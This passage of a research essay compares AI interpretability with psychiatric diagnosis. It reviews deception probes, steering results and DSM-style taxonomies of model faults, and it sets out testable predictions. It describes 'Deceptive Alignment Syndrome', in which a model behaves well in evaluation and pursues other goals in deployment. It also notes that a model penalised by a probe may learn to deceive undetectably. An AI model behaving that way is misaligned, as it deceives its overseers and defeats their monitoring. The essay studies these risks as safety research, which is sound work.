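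Detectors also transfer poorly, as Chekroud and colleagues' schizophrenia models did. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested four models and rejected the idea of a single universal direction for deception in each. New models are a further obstacle because activations mean different things in each network. The component that Jeong found critical in Llama was not critical in a Qwen model, which depended on a different type of component. A Gemma model had no single critical component.

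One behaviour can depend on several internal components, and one component can affect several behaviours, as with genes and disorders. In the *Pressure-Testing* experiments, a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and passing 0.90 took three to five directions. A model can also represent the same kind of behaviour in several ways. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which different types of deception had different representations, though some overlapped heavily. The problem seems milder than in psychiatric genetics, where thousands of variants contribute to one disorder.

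The last difficulty is that changing an internal target may not change the outcome that matters. The replies of Basu and colleagues' Qwen model identified only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, although the probe could identify nearly all of them. The team tried to close this gap in several ways:

- Strengthening the 20 sparse autoencoder latents most associated with hazards changed nothing. This was a weak test, because the autoencoder had learned from only these 400 cases.
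- Pushing the activations towards the pattern found in correct answers worked best. At the highest strength it fixed 19 of the 79 missed cases and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct ones.
- In a second model, which has built-in medical concepts, changing the relevant concepts fixed 17 of 85 missed cases but spoiled 25 of 47 correct ones. Changing random concepts did about as well.

After the best of these interventions, Qwen would identify 80 of the 144 hazards, or 56% instead of 45%. Even 56% may be an overestimate, because the team calculated the direction from the same cases it tried to fix.

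The team may have pushed on a direction that tracks danger but that the model does not use when it chooses an answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers this objection for models playing games and replies that a model with an accurate estimate still fails if it does not act on it. This reply is right about the model's performance, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know which direction it uses.

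*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible, because of growing concern that much of it has had little practical effect. This standard resembles NIMH's rule on target engagement and Khalsa's question about whether a test result would lead to a better decision.

### Taxonomies that borrow from psychiatry

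Some researchers have gone further and borrowed psychiatry's way of classifying mental illness. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) proposed treating harmful AI behaviour as a kind of mental disorder and described the DSM as a comprehensive framework for assessing disorders.

*Model Medicine* is a much more detailed attempt. It defines five syndromes in the format that DSM-III introduced, with required features, exclusions and evidence of impairment. One is "Deceptive Alignment Syndrome", in which a model behaves well during evaluation but pursues other goals in deployment. An auditor would find that definition hard to apply because the symptoms appear only outside evaluation.

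Jeong applied the AI criteria to one case and expects their format to lead two independent assessors to the same diagnosis. But DSM-5 has the same sort of criteria, and doctors in its field trials still agreed poorly on who had depression.

Other parts of *Model Medicine* are closer to RDoC. It scores a model's temperament on four scales from 0 to 100, none of which has an inherently unhealthy end, although it also sorts models into 16 types by their scores. Its "Neural MRI" combines five interpretability methods named after kinds of brain scan. Jeong says these scans cannot diagnose a model without evidence about its behaviour, instructions and history.

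A companion paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), sorts 20 cases by cause instead of symptom, with causes including a model's weights, its instructions and conflicts between the two. RDoC's founders hoped to classify disorders by cause eventually, but *M-CARE*'s evidence is almost entirely behavioural. Eight of the 20 cases come from one AI agent's reports about itself. In one of these, the agent received 76 ambiguous instructions in a month and never asked a clarifying question. Jeong blames training on human preferences, which rewards models for seeming competent, but that explanation came partly from the agent.

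Only one case rests on a controlled experiment, in which Anthropic's Haiku model cooperated 95% of the time by default and 20% under competitive instructions. This is good evidence that the instructions changed the model's behaviour, but it does not show what happened inside the model. Both frameworks therefore share RDoC's ambitions but take the DSM's form and rely mostly on the same kind of evidence as the DSM.

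Jeong does draw one useful lesson about context, which is that a diagnosis needs confirmation from ordinary use. He first classified a Mistral model as disordered because its survival rate in a simulation ranged from 15% to 95%, depending on its persona. He later withdrew the diagnosis because the evidence came from a stress test.

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) applies the network theory of Denny Borsboom, a coauthor, instead of the DSM or RDoC. In this theory, symptoms cause one another. The team trained a type of sparse autoencoder to find 14 units in Google's Gemma 2 that matched human symptoms such as guilt and depressed mood. The units identified sentences expressing the right symptom with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.99. The team also reports that activity in one unit can spread to others and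 sustain itself.

These units still take their labels from human symptoms. Schulz and Scheuber warn that steering with a direction computed from texts about a state may only call up a character that the model learned from text. They examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text.

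They tested that possibility on a study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. When asked how a person would score, three models from other developers predicted both changes. The questionnaire could not distinguish anxiety from a good guess about what an anxious person would answer, but the result does not show that GPT-4 lacked anything like anxiety.

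The most literal use of the DSM is in Milano and Marocco (2026), *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,000 everyday scenarios from the DSM-5 criteria for depression and 1,000 from those for paranoid personality disorder, then trained two models to pick the number of the unhealthy response. Although trained only to pick numbers, the models then completed unrelated sentences more negatively. Narrow training can therefore change a model's language more widely, but this does not show that depression is a natural category for faults in models.

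### Predictions

If the comparison with psychiatry is sound, it should predict what AI researchers will find:

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal markers will succeed first for narrow flaws with one strong cause, such as a hidden trigger phrase | A marker finds such flaws in models that the testers did not train, while general deception detectors still miss new kinds of lie | A general detector catches new kinds of lie before any marker for a narrow flaw works on such models |
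| Detectors will do worse on flaws that arise in ordinary training than on planted ones | Detection rates fall as model organisms become more realistic | Detectors do equally well on accidental flaws that developers discover by other means |
| Probes will lose accuracy in new settings, and more examples from the old settings will not restore it | Accuracy improves when researchers add new kinds of setting, but not when they add more examples of the same kind | More examples of the same kind close the gap |
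| Developers will need behavioural evidence to interpret internal markers | Two markers agree in one context and disagree in another, and only the model's behaviour shows which is right | A marker found without behavioural labels reliably predicts misbehaviour in new contexts |
| Detecting a problem will be easier than correcting it | Steering continues to fix far fewer errors than probes detect | Steering fixes most of the errors that a probe detects and causes few new ones |
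| Disputes about mechanisms will end sooner than in psychiatry | Independent teams with the same weights agree on which components cause a behaviour | Such teams keep reaching different answers |

The first prediction comes from the difference between general paresis, which had one large cause, and depression, which probably has many small ones. It is the most likely to fail, because a language model needs to keep track of what is true to predict many kinds of text, so it might develop one general representation of truth that a lie detector could use. Friedman and Duede cite work by Bürger and colleagues, who found a truth direction that carries over to unseen topics and a second that depends on whether a statement is negated.

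The second and fifth predictions are less risky, because Minder's and Basu's results already suggest they are right. Researchers could test the second more thoroughly by training versions of the same model organism with increasing amounts of unrelated text and measuring how quickly the detection rate falls.

### Whether psychiatry is a fair guide

One field's history is weak evidence about another. Someone who compared AI with infectious disease or cardiology would expect knowledge of mechanisms to be very useful. Psychiatry is also a pessimistic comparison, because most of the conditions that doctors managed to explain have moved to other specialties.

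By a rough calculation, psychiatry's record should change our minds only a little. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that internal evidence will one day support reliable claims about a model's dispositions. Suppose also that psychiatry's difficulties were 90% likely if such claims are out of reach for AI, and 60% likely even if they are achievable, because brains are much harder to measure. Psychiatry's record then lowers the chance from 50% to 40%. The inputs are guesses, but anyone who thinks brains and neural networks differ greatly should choose similar ones.

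The objection is strong against using psychiatry to forecast whether interpretability will succeed. It is weaker against the specific warnings, because researchers have found unreliable labels, confounds and ineffective interventions in work on AI models, and those findings don't depend on RDoC. Psychiatry's record mainly helps researchers decide what to check, such as whether a probe still works on a model and in a setting that weren't used to train the probe.

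AI models may also be harder to judge than patients in some respects. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a rat has never read a description of the behaviour it shows, whereas a language model has been trained on textbooks, questionnaires and accounts of how people answer them. Patients also do not normally change in response to a scan, but if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in a way that the probe misses.

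Psychiatrists have also studied the same organ for more than a century, but AI developers often replace a model within months and have to train and test their probes again on each new one.
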